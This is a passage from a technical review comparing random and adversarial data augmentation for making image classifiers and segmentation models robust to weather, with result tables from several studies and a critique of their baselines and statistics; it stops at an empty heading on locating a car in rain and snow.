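| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 36.5 | 39.5 | 47.4 | 48.9 |
| MNIST-M (digits on photographic backgrounds) | 59.0 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
| USPS (handwritten postal digits) | 81.2 | 83.2 | 83.1 | 84.0 |

The gain on house numbers is some of the best evidence for adversarial policies, because these are real photographs that played no part in the search. The list from evolutionary search beats random tuples by 9.4 points with six runs each, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. White digits on black look very unlike house numbers, and random draws seldom produce the most damaging colour changes. Fewer than one random tuple in 1,000 could push the network's accuracy below a certain threshold, but evolutionary search reliably found tuples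 that did. Search is most useful when, as here, the helpful alterations are allowed but rare.

The advantage depends on the test, though. It disappears on postal digits, which differ from MNIST only in shape, and random tuples do best on random hue shifts. Evolutionary search finds more damaging tuples than random search, but models trained with the two lists perform almost equally well. As in the comparison by Blaas and colleagues, a stronger adversary did not clearly improve training.

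A similar experiment on photographs of animals and vehicles is much less informative. Volpi and Murino trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on STL, a set of photographs from another source. Accuracy was 46.6% without augmentation, 50.3% with random tuples and 53.4% with the evolutionary list. But the random run lasted 200 epochs, while the adversarial runs lasted at least 500, with five epochs after each of 100 searches before the learning rate began to fall. The longer training could account for the 3.1-point gap between the evolutionary list and random tuples.

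### Street images with altered colours

The segmentation experiment is closest to the weather problem. It uses CamVid, a small street-image dataset with 367 training images, and trains all models for 300 epochs. The adversarial runs search for a new tuple every ten epochs. The scores are pixel accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Test images | No augmentation | Random tuples | List from random search | List from evolutionary search |
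|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.2 | 85.1 | 85.4 | 85.1 |
| Worst tuple from random search | 45.8 | 81.2 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| Worst tuple from evolutionary search | 31.1 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.2 |

The altered test images are ordinary CamVid images with programmed colour changes, not rendered weather or photographs of real weather. Volpi and Murino compare some of these changes to the light at dawn or sunset, which is reasonable, but a uniform colour change is a poor imitation of fog or a lit street at night.

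Random tuples provide at least 96% of the improvement from the best adversarial list. The remaining lead of 1.3 points is weak evidence for the adversarial list, since scores varied by roughly a point between training runs and each search used only 30 test images. Pixel accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on small objects such as pedestrians. The test favours the adversarial models as well, because they trained on the output of the same search that produced the test images.

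The survey *Semantic Image Segmentation* (2023) cites this work as showing that worst-case augmentation can improve the robustness of segmentation models. It does so compared with no augmentation, by as much as 51 points. But that comparison doesn't show whether the worst-case part is necessary, and it mostly wasn't necessary on CamVid.

The contrast with the digits may arise because the street photographs used for training already vary widely in colour and brightness, so a moderately wide random scheme probably leaves few gaps for a search to fill. If so, a search over weather settings would be most likely to help where random draws rarely produce a condition that matters, such as a particular combination of darkness, rain and glare.

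### Searching the weights of an image network

*Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021) does not use a list of operations. Its method, AdA, passes each image through a pretrained image-to-image network, such as one built to sharpen or compress photographs, and uses gradients to find small changes to the network's weights that make the output hard to classify. AdA limits the size of these changes relative to the weights in each layer, which keeps the image recognisable, and uses a further check to catch outputs that differ too much from the original. Because AdA searches separately for each image, it is not strictly a policy, but it is the adversarial counterpart of DeepAugment's random distortions.

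The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at reduced resolution. The AdA results use four image networks. ImageNet-R is the set of paintings, toys and other renditions mentioned earlier.

| Training | Mean corruption error | Error on programmed weather | Accuracy on ImageNet-V2 | Accuracy on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.40 | 53.05 | 62.97 | 18.04 |
| DeepAugment | 73.04 | 47.68 | 60.50 | 21.67 |
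| AdA | 75.03 | 47.08 | 61.30 | 24.43 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 70.05 | 44.67 | 60.11 | 22.32 |
| AugMix, DeepAugment and AdA | 62.90 | 44.88 | 57.57 | 27.83 |

AdA alone has a higher corruption error than DeepAugment, and Calian and colleagues acknowledge that it works best in combination. Adding AdA to the two random methods lowers the overall error by more than seven points but leaves the error on weather essentially unchanged. Most of the improvement is in digital damage such as pixelation, where the error falls from 59.13 to 44.34. One possible reason the weather error did not improve is that the search could not produce some weather effects. When Calian and colleagues tried to reproduce the CIFAR-10-C corruptions by changing the weights of two of their networks, they succeeded with most types but not with snow or brightness.

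The results on natural shifts are mixed. AdA helps with renditions, but on the new photographs of ImageNet-V2 every version in the paper scores below standard training, and the best reaches 61.65. On CIFAR-10.1, a fresh test set for CIFAR-10, the version with a single sharpening network raised accuracy from 82.60 to 86.55 by itself and from 89.90 to 90.35 when added to AugMix. When Calian and colleagues added it to AugMix and DeepAugment together, accuracy fell from 89.95 to 87.35. They describe a trade-off between robustness to programmed corruptions and to natural shifts, and the combination with the lowest corruption error lost accuracy on both sets of new photographs.

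## Random and adversarial search inside a weather model

The cleanest comparison of random and worst-case augmentation gives both the same weather generator and changes only how its settings are chosen. Robey and colleagues made this comparison in 2020, and Martínez-Martínez and colleagues repeated it in January 2026. In synthetic snow, the two approaches performed about equally. In synthetic rain, a gradient search for hard settings scored about four points higher than random selection in the 2026 study, but the severity of the training weather mattered more than the search method.

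### A generator learned from two sets of images

Unlike fog, snow on a traffic sign has no simple equation, so Robey and colleagues learned their weather model from images, using the image generator MUNIT (Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation). MUNIT needs one set of clear images and one set of snowy images. The images need no labels, and the two sets don't have to show the same signs.

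MUNIT has an encoder and a decoder for each set. The encoder splits an image into a content code, which should describe the sign, and a style code, which should describe the weather and light. The decoder rebuilds the image from the two codes. To add snow to a clear image $x$, the program keeps its content code, replaces its style code with a new one, $z$, and passes both to the decoder for snowy images:

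$$G(x,z)=D_{\text{snow}}\big(E_{\text{content}}(x),\,z\big)$$

The code $z$ is the nuisance parameter, written $\delta$ in the earlier formulas. Changing $z$ changes how the snow looks, ideally from a dusting to a blizzard.

The generator's training loss has three parts. The first penalizes bad reconstructions of ordinary images. The second penalizes translated images from which an encoder can't recover the content and style codes. The third comes from a second network trained to distinguish generated snowy images from those in the snowy set, which pushes the generator to imitate that set. Only the penalty on the content code directly discourages changes to the sign during translation, so an unusual $z$ could still damage it.

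The style code has two numbers for small images and eight for larger ones, and Robey and colleagues limited each number to the range from −1 to 1. MUNIT is trained with style codes drawn from a standard normal distribution. Only about 5% of eight-number codes drawn this way have every number within the limits, so both random and adversarial training leave out most of the generator's more unusual styles.

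The generator's quality strongly affects the classifier's accuracy. Robey and colleagues saved eight versions of one generator, after 10 to 4,000 training steps, and trained classifiers with each. The earliest version produced noise and gave almost no benefit, and accuracy rose as the generator improved. The experiment changed the contrast of house numbers rather than the weather. It also compared good images with broken ones, so it doesn't show that a realistic generator beats a crude but recognisable one.

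### Three rules for choosing the code

The three training rules that Robey and colleagues propose all use the trained generator to add altered images to the clear ones. Each rule has a number $k$ that controls how much computation it uses.

Model-based data augmentation (MDA) draws $k$ random codes for each image, uses a learned generator instead of an equation to render the weather from each code, and trains on all $k$ results.

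Model-based robust training (MRT) also draws random codes, but trains on only one altered copy of each image. Its published algorithm is a form of worst-of-$k$ selection that chooses codes for the whole batch together instead of for each image separately. In each of $k$ rounds, it draws a code for every image in the batch and adds up the losses. It then keeps all the codes from the round with the highest total.

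The published MRT is a very weak adversary because it chooses the round with the highest total loss for the whole batch, rather than the worst round for each image. Suppose a batch has two images, with invented losses of 1.8 and 0.4 in the first round and 0.6 and 1.2 in the second. MRT keeps the first round because its total is higher (2.2 against 1.8), which gives an average loss of 1.1. Choosing separately for each image would give 1.8 and 1.2, an average of 1.5, while a random round would average 1.0. In a batch of 64, high and low losses cancel even more. If the losses vary independently, MRT raises the average loss by only about an eighth as much as separate choices would.

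Model-based adversarial training (MAT) follows the gradient. It starts every image at $z=0$ and takes $k$ steps of

$$z\;\leftarrow\;\Pi_{\mathcal Z}\big[\,z+\alpha\,\nabla_z\,\ell(G(x,z),\,y;\,w)\,\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_{\mathcal Z}$ moves any code that leaves the allowed range back to its edge. An image's loss depends only on its own code, so MAT, unlike the published MRT, does search for each image separately. It requires a generator with a usable gradient. It also has no random element of its own, because the same image and the same classifier always lead to the same code.

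### Snow, haze and rain on traffic signs

Robey and colleagues tested the rules on traffic sign images from CURE-TSR, and they confirm that the weather in these images is artificial. For each condition, they trained the generator on clear images and unlabelled images of that weather, then trained the classifier on labelled clear images and the copies generated from them. The table gives accuracy in percent on separate test images of the same weather.

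| Test images | Clear images only | MDA | MRT | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 52.0 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 72.3 |
| Haze | 57.2 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 74.6 |
| Rain | 62.6 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 75.3 |

Averaged over the three conditions, training with randomly generated weather scores 15.5 points higher than training on clear images alone. MRT adds another 1.2 points and MAT another 1.3. Random draws are best in snow and worst in haze and rain.

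By default, however, MDA used three random copies of each image, while MRT and MAT used ten draws or steps to produce one copy. MDA's classifier therefore learned from three times as many weather images per training step, and those images carried three times as much weight in its loss relative to the clear image. Either difference could have helped or hurt MDA.

Robey and colleagues varied $k$ to see how much the amount of search matters. They again tested a change other than weather, from dark to bright house numbers.

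| $k$ | MDA | MRT | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.7 | 81.2 | 81.9 |
| 5 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 75.6 |
| 10 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 75.7 |
| 20 | 80.3 | 83.2 | 79.9 |
| 50 | 79.7 | 82.5 | 76.3 |

When $k$ is 1, MDA and MRT are the same procedure, because there is only one draw to choose from. The half-point gap between them in the first row must therefore be due to chance, and the half-point gap in snow could be too.

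MRT improves by up to two points with more draws, while MAT loses about six points between one step and five. Robey and colleagues suggest that MAT finds harder images as it takes more steps. If so, harder images made training worse here, as they did when AugMax's search continued past the first mistake. MRT may avoid the problem because its selection raises the loss so little.

These scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's main results, where MRT scores 70.9 and MAT scores 52.2 on the same change in brightness. The two experiments must differ in something other than $k$, and that difference changed MAT's score by more than 20 points.

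### One draw against the worst of ten

Robey's 2024 thesis compares MRT with one draw to MRT with ten. This comparison is better matched because both train on one generated copy per image and only the selection differs. The generator and the classifiers trained only on clear images and the mildest of CURE-TSR's five levels of weather. The table shows accuracy at the most severe level, with five training runs per test.

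| Test images, level 5 | No generator | One random draw | Worst of ten | Five random draws (MDA) | Gradient search (MAT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 52.8 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 68.5 | 58.3 |
| Haze | 51.2 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 62.5 | 47.0 |
| Rain | 80.4 | 81.3 | 81.6 | 79.8 | 63.3 |

Training on the worst of ten draws never does worse than training on one random draw in these conditions, at this level or at levels 2 to 4. This weak adversary gives a small but fairly consistent benefit, averaging about half a point over the 12 tests and reaching at most 1.7 points, in haze at level 4. Training on five random draws does better still in heavy haze but worse in rain, so using more weather images is not reliably better than selecting the worst one.

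Robey's thesis is more negative, concluding that one draw generally beats ten and that diversity may matter more than adversarial choice. Several of its contrast and brightness tests support this, but its weather results point slightly the other way.

Gradient search is the exception. In heavy rain, MAT scores 17 points below a classifier that never used the generator, although it was the best rule for rain in the 2020 table. The training images differed between the experiments, but the other rules changed rank less. Robey's explanation is that MAT searches near its starting point, while random draws cover the whole range of codes. The gradient may also lead to codes at which the generator makes the sign unreadable, and training on such images would explain a score below the baseline.

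### The 2026 comparison

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues made the main comparison fairer. Under every rule, the classifier trained on each clear image and one altered copy of it, weighted equally, so MDA no longer had extra weather images. MRT used ten draws and MAT used ten gradient steps. The classifier was the same small network as in 2020, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They trained it for 100 epochs on 19,610 clear 32×32-pixel sign images and repeated each run with five random seeds.

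They describe MRT as drawing ten codes per example and keeping the one with the highest loss. This may mean that they choose a code separately for each image, which would make their MRT a stronger adversary than the published algorithm.

They also trained with each rule at severities 2 and 5 on the dataset's five-level scale. The table gives accuracy at the highest test severity for the most relevant combinations.

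| Test images, severity 5 | Training severity | MDA | MRT | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 5 | 76.1 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| Rain | 5 | 59.2 | 59.5 | 62.8 |
| Rain | 2 | 66.1 | – | 70.2 |

In snow, the three rules all reach about 76%, while a classifier trained only on clear images scores below 70%. Searching ten times as much brings no improvement.

In rain, MAT leads MDA by 3.6 points when the training weather is severe and by 4.1 points when it is mild. MRT does not have this lead, so in this case following the gradient helped more than ten random draws did.

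Changing the training severity had a larger effect. Training on milder rain raised MDA's score by 6.9 points and MAT's by 7.4. Random draws of mild rain (66.1) also beat an adversarial search through severe rain (62.8). An engineer who compared MDA at severity 5 with MAT at severity 2 would find a gap of 11 points and could easily credit all of it to the adversary.

Surprisingly, training with mild rain worked better on the heaviest rain than training with severe rain. Severe generated rain may hide too much of a sign that is only 32 pixels wide, or the generator may imitate heavy rain poorly. For snow, however, MRT trained at severity 5 did two to three points better on the heaviest test images than MRT trained at severity 2.

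A search limited to severe rain could not have found the milder images, which lay outside its allowed range.

### How certain is the lead in rain?

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared the best version of MDA with the best version of MAT at the highest severity. They used Welch's t-test, which checks whether the averages of two sets of runs differ without assuming that the sets have equal variance.

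In snow, the difference in accuracy between MDA and MAT had a p-value of 0.650 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 points in MDA's favour to 1.3 points in MAT's, so any real difference in this experiment is probably small. In rain, the p-value was 0.016 and the interval for MAT's lead was 1.0 to 7.2 points.

In rain, MDA's drop in accuracy is statistically significant at the paper's threshold of 0.05, although the abstract states that MDA performs comparably without a significant drop. The abstract's claim is correct for snow.

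The result in rain is still less secure than its p-value of 0.016 suggests. The paper reports four such tests, and a standard correction for four tests would lower the threshold to 0.0125, so the result would no longer be significant. If all five runs used the same generator, the test also doesn't account for how much the result would change with a newly trained one, which could be a lot given how erratic MAT was in Robey's experiments.

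The other two tests compared calibration, and neither difference was significant (p-values of 0.591 and 0.343). In the heaviest snow, the calibration error was about 20% with all three rules and above 30% with clear images alone. So generated weather made the classifier less overconfident, but how the weather was chosen made little difference.

Two hybrid rules start MAT's gradient search from a code chosen either at random or as the worst of ten. The hybrids brought no clear benefit, although this should fix MAT's lack of variety. In the heaviest rain, the worst-of-ten hybrid scored 60.1, below plain MAT's 62.8, despite doing about twice as much searching.

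MAT trained at severity 5 comes first in the paper's overall ranking, which averages the reciprocal of each method's rank over all the tests. A method scores 1 for first place and 0.5 for second, whether the gap in accuracy is four points or a tenth of a point. This exaggerates small leads, so the accuracies are a better guide. The paper recommends MAT for severe weather, but the accuracies support that only for rain.

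### The weak AugMix baseline

AugMix did badly in the 2026 study, scoring 29.7% in the heaviest rain, compared with 57.9% for training on clear images alone. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues conclude that random generic alterations are not enough for weather.

They trained AugMix with ordinary cross-entropy on the clear and blended images instead of its usual consistency loss. This made the methods comparable but removed part of AugMix. The missing loss probably doesn't explain the whole failure, because blending without it had already halved the error rate on CIFAR-10-C. AugMix fell 28 points below ordinary training, which suggests that the settings were a poor fit for these tiny signs or this small network.

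The 2020 paper has a similar oddity. Robey and colleagues trained classifiers on 50 ImageNet classes and tested them on ImageNet-C, where MDA raised accuracy in snow from 20.9% to 31.1%. They report that AugMix scored 1.1% in snow and 0.56% with changed brightness. Random guessing among 50 classes would give 2%, so the AugMix baseline was probably trained or evaluated incorrectly. In fog, AugMix's score looks normal, and its 29.1% beat MDA's 24.6%.

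Three members of the 2026 team had earlier compared the methods on changes in brightness and contrast and found AugMix at least as accurate as the generator-based rules. Whether a learned generator is better than generic mixing is therefore much less settled than the 2026 scores suggest. The comparison also favors the generator because it learns from images of the kind of weather in the test, while AugMix uses none.

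### Random snow against optimized snow

The experiments so far test whether adversarial training helps on ordinary weather. In *Distracting Downpour*, Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2023) offer evidence on the reverse, whether random training helps against weather chosen by an adversary. Their task is optical flow, in which a network estimates how far each point moves between two video frames.

The weather model is a program that places thousands of particles in a three-dimensional scene. Snowflakes disappear behind objects, look larger near the camera and move consistently from one frame to the next. Other settings turn the particles into rain, fog or sparks. Because the program is differentiable, an attack can follow the gradient to adjust each particle's position, colour and transparency until the network's motion estimate is as close as possible to zero. The optimized snow looks like random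 snow to a person.

Schmalfuss and colleagues then retrained RAFT, a widely used flow network, with random snow added to none, half or all of one group of training frames from the animated film Sintel. The table shows how many pixels, on average, the weather shifts the network's estimates, so lower is better.

| Frames with random snow | Random snow | Optimized snow | Optimized rain | Optimized fog |
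|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.19 | 9.93 | 8.02 | 0.87 |
| Half | 0.91 | 3.76 | 5.96 | 0.93 |
| All | 0.83 | 3.48 | 5.61 | 1.04 |

Adding random snow to half of the frames reduced the damage from optimized snow by 62% and from optimized rain by 26%. It did not help against fog, which looks much less like falling snow than rain does. We would expect this pattern from Mintun and colleagues' idea that augmentations protect against what they resemble.

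Ordinary accuracy also did not drop when half the frames had snow. The error rate on KITTI, a set of real driving scenes, fell from 5.65% to 5.54%. With snow in every frame, it was 5.69%, and the error on one of the two versions of Sintel's test set rose from 3.17 to 3.38.

Random sampling can therefore provide much of the protection that might seem to require an adversary. Schmalfuss and colleagues trained no network on optimized snow, so the experiment does not show whether random sampling protects as well as adversarial training would. They argue that adversarial training would be much slower, which is plausible because optimizing the snow for Sintel's test frames alone can take several days on a data-centre GPU. The attacked frames also came from Sintel's training scenes, so protection could be weaker in unfamiliar scenes.

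### Beyond the generator's own weather

In the main comparisons on traffic signs, the generator learned from the same kind of synthetic weather as the test. This isolates the choice of code well, but it makes the task easier for random draws, because a search can add little if the generator already covers the test weather.

Robey and colleagues also trained a classifier for the snow in CURE-TSR using a generator that had learned snow from ImageNet-C. A classifier trained only on clear images scored 52.0%. With the ImageNet-C generator, MDA scored 62.2%, and MRT and MAT both scored 59.4%. All three had scored between 72% and 75% with a generator that had learned from CURE-TSR's own snow. Changing the generator thus lowered each rule's score by at least 12 points, while the three rules differed by at most three points with either generator.

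Random draws may not have won that test. In five other rows of the same results table, the scores listed under MDA appear in Robey's thesis under MRT with ten draws. The labels in the snow row may have been mixed up too, but the generator's large effect doesn't depend on the labels.

Real weather would make the mismatch worse. A generator trained on synthetic snow cannot be expected to produce slush on the road, drops on the windshield or headlight glare, and neither random draws nor a gradient search can find a code for an effect the generator never learned. An engineer could instead train the generator on unlabelled photographs of real snow, but these experiments don't show how the three rules would then compare. They also used closely cropped signs, so they provide little evidence about segmentation, where a generator has to keep every car and pedestrian in place.

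The only real photographs in these comparisons that resemble any of the four conditions are dark pictures of house numbers. In his thesis, Robey trained classifiers on bright pictures from SVHN, using a generator that had learned the change in brightness, and tested them on dark ones. He labels the two groups day and night but sorted them by average pixel value, so a dark wall photographed at noon could count as night. Accuracy was 33.3% without the generator, 68.2% with one random draw, 66.5% with the worst of ten and 19.3% with gradient search.

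Results for the reverse change, from dark to bright traffic signs, show that the ranking is unstable. On these real photographs, MAT led MDA by 64.8 to 48.3 in the 2020 paper, but MDA led MAT by 82.0 to 74.8 in the thesis, which used a somewhat different set-up.

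## Comparisons on real street images

On real street photographs, adversarial augmentation has beaten random augmentation by a few points, but the clearest advantage comes from test sets that don't separate bad weather from good. On ACDC, a method guided by the model's weaknesses did well in fog and rain. However, it favours easy alterations, and a version without this guidance scored slightly higher overall. A third study reports large gains on one rainy and one snowy drive, but the random augmentation it used for comparison was so harsh that it sometimes ruined the model.

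### Sensitivity-guided training on ACDC

In *Sensitivity-Informed Augmentation for Robust Segmentation*, Zheng, Clements and colleagues (2024) trained segmentation models on clear Cityscapes images and tested them on ACDC. Their method uses 24 simple alterations. Twelve raise or lower one property of the colours (red, green, blue, hue, saturation or brightness), ten shear, shift or rotate the image, and the last two add noise and blur.

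Four times during training, the method measures how the current model responds to each alteration at increasing strengths $\alpha$. It records the model's mIoU on the altered images, $M(\alpha)$, and the kernel inception distance $K(\alpha)$, which measures how far the altered images have moved from the originals in the features of a pretrained network. It combines them in a sensitivity curve:

$$g(\alpha)=\frac{M(0)-M(\alpha)}{M(0)-M(\alpha_{\max})}-\frac{K(\alpha)}{K(\alpha_{\max})}+\frac{2\alpha}{\alpha_{\max}}$$

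The first term is the share of the total drop in mIoU that has happened by strength $\alpha$, and the second is the share of the total change in the images. The curve runs from 0 to 2, and the method picks the five strengths at which it reaches 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Suppose that at 30% of full strength, 60% of the mIoU drop has happened but only 10% of the change in the images. Then $g$ is 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.6 = 1.1, so two of the five strengths lie below that point. If the two shares had been equal, only one would. The method therefore picks more strengths in the range where small changes in the images lower mIoU a lot.

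So far this resembles a search for weaknesses, but the next step works against it. When the method draws one of the five strengths for a training image, the probability is

$$p(\alpha_i)=\frac{M(\alpha_i)^2}{\sum_j M(\alpha_j)^2}$$

If the model scores 60, 50 and 30 at three strengths, the probabilities of using them are 51%, 36% and 13%. Uniform sampling would use each a third of the time, and worst-case augmentation would always use the strength that scores 30. A figure caption in the paper describes the opposite rule, with harder strengths more likely, but the main text agrees with the formula. Zheng and colleagues prefer easier images because earlier work found that segmentation models with higher clean scores are also more robust.

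The 2024 abstract calls this method adversarial training, but its formula shows that it is not worst-case augmentation. The conference version, *Adaptive Sensitivity Analysis for Robust Augmentation against Natural Corruptions in Image Segmentation* (Zheng, Wei and colleagues, 2025), describes the method as sensitivity-guided instead. It reports that the analysis runs about ten times faster than earlier sensitivity analysis.

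The table lists mIoU for PSPNet, a 2017 segmentation network, from the 2024 version. The "standard recipe" is the best training configuration that the maintainers of a widely used software library provide for PSPNet.

| Training | Clear Cityscapes | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | All of ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing and cropping only | 35.7 | 22.9 | 21.2 | 4.1 | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| AugMix | 66.7 | 32.7 | 27.8 | 10.9 | 21.3 | 22.2 |
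| AutoAugment | 69.6 | 35.3 | 29.0 | 15.5 | 27.2 | 26.9 |
| TrivialAugment | 45.7 | 39.4 | 27.8 | 13.6 | 25.5 | 26.0 |
| RandAugment | 45.2 | 38.8 | 29.1 | 14.0 | 24.5 | 26.0 |
| Standard recipe | 69.9 | 47.1 | 32.6 | 8.5 | 29.9 | 25.8 |
| Sensitivity-guided | 71.8 | 48.6 | 34.5 | 9.2 | 29.9 | 26.3 |

The paper's table of results by condition almost certainly swaps the headings for mIoU and mean class accuracy, so these figures correct for that. Under the printed headings, mIoU would exceed mean class accuracy in every row, which is impossible. The paper's table of overall ACDC scores has the two columns in the right order. Because of the swap, the paper reports a relative gain in fog of 78.9% over resizing and cropping, but the correct column gives 113%.

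### Who wins depends on the average

The sensitivity-guided method leads in fog and rain and effectively ties with the standard recipe in snow, where it is 0.02 points ahead. AutoAugment leads at night and overall, even though the four conditions are equal in size and a simple average of their scores would put the sensitivity-guided method first, with 30.6 against 26.7 for AutoAugment.

*LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ACDC benchmark computes the overall IoU of each class from the pooled pixels of all conditions, rather than averaging the scores for each condition. Suppose that by day a model finds 80 of 100 person pixels with no false alarms, for an IoU of 80%. At night it finds none of 20 person pixels and labels 200 dark pixels as people, for an IoU of 0%. The average is 40%, but the pooled IoU is 80/320, or 25%. False alarms at night count against the correct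 pixels from the other conditions, so a model that fails badly in the dark loses more than a quarter of its score.

Both numbers are valid, but which one matters depends on how the model will be used. An engineer whose cars never drive at night would prefer the sensitivity-guided model, while one who needs a single model for all conditions might prefer AutoAugment.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the weak night score to equal weighting. Each of the 24 alterations gets 1/25 of the training images and the remaining 1/25 stay clean, so only 4% of the images have their overall brightness lowered. They suggest drawing dark images more often. That seems sensible, but someone would have to decide in advance that night matters, whereas a loss-guided method is meant to find such gaps automatically. This one can't, because its formula sets only the strength of each alteration and not how often it appears.

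### The control inside the study

The best evidence on whether the guidance helps is the study's own ablation, which includes a version with uniform sampling and no sensitivity analysis. The table again gives mIoU. "Programmed damage" means the ImageNet-C corruptions applied to Cityscapes.

| Version | Clear Cityscapes | The 24 alterations | Programmed damage | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.8 | 58.4 | 32.6 | 26.3 |
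| Uniform sampling | 69.7 | 52.9 | 31.4 | 27.1 |
| Geometric alterations only | 70.2 | 55.5 | 31.4 | 27.2 |
| Colour alterations only | 42.4 | 50.0 | 23.4 | 24.4 |

The guidance raises the score by 5.5 points on the alterations used in training and by 1.2 on synthetic corruptions, but lowers it by 0.8 on real weather. The loss could easily be chance, since the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. Still, a researcher who looked only at the synthetic results would have picked a method that had no advantage in real fog, rain, snow and darkness.

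The version with only geometric alterations has the highest ACDC score of any model in the study, including AutoAugment's, even though its training added no changes in colour or brightness. This is surprising because rotating and shearing street images should do little for fog if augmentations mostly protect against what they resemble. Perhaps these alterations mainly help with ACDC's different camera and roads. The version with only colour alterations scores lower, but its clean score of 42.4 suggests that something else went wrong in that run.

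On IDD, a set of ordinary street images from India, the full method scores 33.8 and the standard recipe 32.5. This lead of 1.3 points is larger than the 0.5-point lead on ACDC, which also suggests that the method's benefit is not specific to weather. TrivialAugment, a purely random method, scores 33.7 on IDD.

### Weak starting points

Several of the baselines are too weak to support firm conclusions. PSPNet scores 69.9 on clear Cityscapes with the standard recipe, about twice the 35.7 it scores here with resizing and cropping alone. RandAugment and TrivialAugment score about 45 on clear Cityscapes, far below AugMix, but beat AugMix by almost four points on ACDC. RandAugment would look remarkably robust if methods were compared by how much their scores drop in bad weather, but its drop is small partly because its clear-weather score is low.

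More strangely, the model trained with only resizing and cropping scores 35.7 on clean images but 44.5 on the 24 alterations of those images. A working model should do worse on altered images. The colour-only version shows the same pattern (42.4 and 50.0), so some of these scores may come from different training runs. The weak runs may also have stopped too early, since training ended when the validation score levelled off or after 160,000 iterations.

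Even the best models in the study perform poorly by outside standards. The DeepLabv3+ that Sakaridis and colleagues trained only on Cityscapes outscored every PSPNet in the first table in rain, in snow and at night. The sensitivity-guided model and the standard recipe beat it only in fog. Because the networks differ, this comparison doesn't test the augmentations. However, a ranking among models that score between 4 and 16 at night is weak evidence of how models that work better in the dark would rank.

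### Six numbers for the style of an image

Zhong, Zhao and colleagues (2022) compare a real adversary with a random control in *Adversarial Style Augmentation for Domain Generalized Urban-Scene Segmentation*. Their method, AdvStyle, changes only the mean and standard deviation of each of the three colour channels. These six numbers describe an image's overall brightness, contrast and tint, which Zhong and colleagues call its style.

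Suppose $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of one channel. For every image in a batch, the method:

1. computes $\bar x=(x-\mu)/\sigma$, the image with its style removed;
2. starts from the image's own style, holds the network fixed and takes one step uphill on the loss;
3. puts the new style back, and trains on both the original and the altered image.

The second and third steps are

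$$\mu^+=\mu+\gamma\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mu},\qquad \sigma^+=\sigma+\gamma\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \sigma},\qquad x^+=\bar x\,\sigma^++\mu^+$$

with a step size $\gamma$ of 3. For example, take a red channel with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the gradients are 0.02 and −0.01 (invented numbers), the new values are 0.46 and 0.17. A pixel at 0.20 moves to 0.29 and one at 0.60 moves to 0.63, so the channel becomes brighter and flatter, much as it would in light haze.

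Changing the six style numbers could reproduce the optical fog model $I=Rt+L(1-t)$ exactly if everything in a photograph were equally far away. The new values for each channel would be $\sigma^+=t\sigma$ and $\mu^+=t\mu+(1-t)L$. For example, at $t=0.37$ under a sky of brightness 220, a channel with mean 100 and standard deviation 50 would end up with a mean of about 176 and a standard deviation of about 18.5. On a real street, the effect of fog depends on distance, which no choice of six numbers can reproduce. Changing these numbers also cannot light a street lamp or cover a sidewalk with snow.

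The method produces less realistic images, but it keeps every pixel's position and label unchanged. The search also takes little computation, since Zhong and colleagues found that one step works about as well as several.

### Random styles against adversarial styles

They trained DeepLabv3+ on GTAV, a set of street scenes from a video game, and tested it on street photographs from Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary. They also trained all the models in the table with random colour changes and blur. RandStyle changes the style at random, MixStyle blends it with the style of another training image, and CrossStyle swaps it for the style of another training image. The scores are mIoU, averaged over three runs.

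| Training | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style change | 29.0 | 25.1 | 28.2 | 27.4 |
| RandStyle | 33.4 | 34.1 | 31.7 | 33.1 |
| MixStyle | 35.5 | 32.4 | 35.9 | 34.6 |
| CrossStyle | 37.3 | 32.4 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| AdvStyle | 39.6 | 35.5 | 37.0 | 37.4 |

AdvStyle performs best on all three sets. Random styles provide 57% of its average improvement, and the adversary adds the other 4.3 points. The adversary's gain is larger than AugMax's over AugMix, and it holds on real photographs.

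The adversary's advantage depends on which random method it is compared with. RandStyle, the simplest, does worse than the other two on Cityscapes and Mapillary. Against the best random method for each test set, the adversary's lead shrinks to 2.4 points on Cityscapes, 1.4 on BDD100K and 1.1 on Mapillary, though choosing that method after seeing the results slightly favors the random side. Still, the choice of random method matters about as much as the adversary does, and the width of the range from which RandStyle draws its styles would matter about as much too.

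The choice of search space also matters. Zhong and colleagues tried AdvPixel, a pixel-level adversary, with the same colour changes and blur. It averaged 34.0, which is 3.4 points below AdvStyle and within a point of all three random methods.

The paper does not split these scores by weather, so we can't tell from them how the models do in fog, rain, snow or darkness. Cityscapes is almost entirely clear and dry, and AdvStyle's 6.2-point lead over RandStyle there reflects how well the models transfer from game graphics to real cameras. BDD100K is the only one of the three sets that we know has a sizeable share of night, rain and snow, and AdvStyle's lead over RandStyle is smallest there. This is weak evidence, since BDD100K also differs from the others in country and camera, but it gives no reason to expect a larger gain from adversarial augmentation in bad weather.

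With ResNet-101 as the backbone (the part of a network that extracts features), AdvStyle raised the average by 5.9 points for an ordinary network and by 6.1 for IBN-Net, which uses instance normalization in some of its layers. IBN-Net gained this much even though instance normalization already discards much of an image's style. The benefits of the two methods therefore seem to add up, as they appeared to do in AugMax.

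### Locating a car in rain and snow

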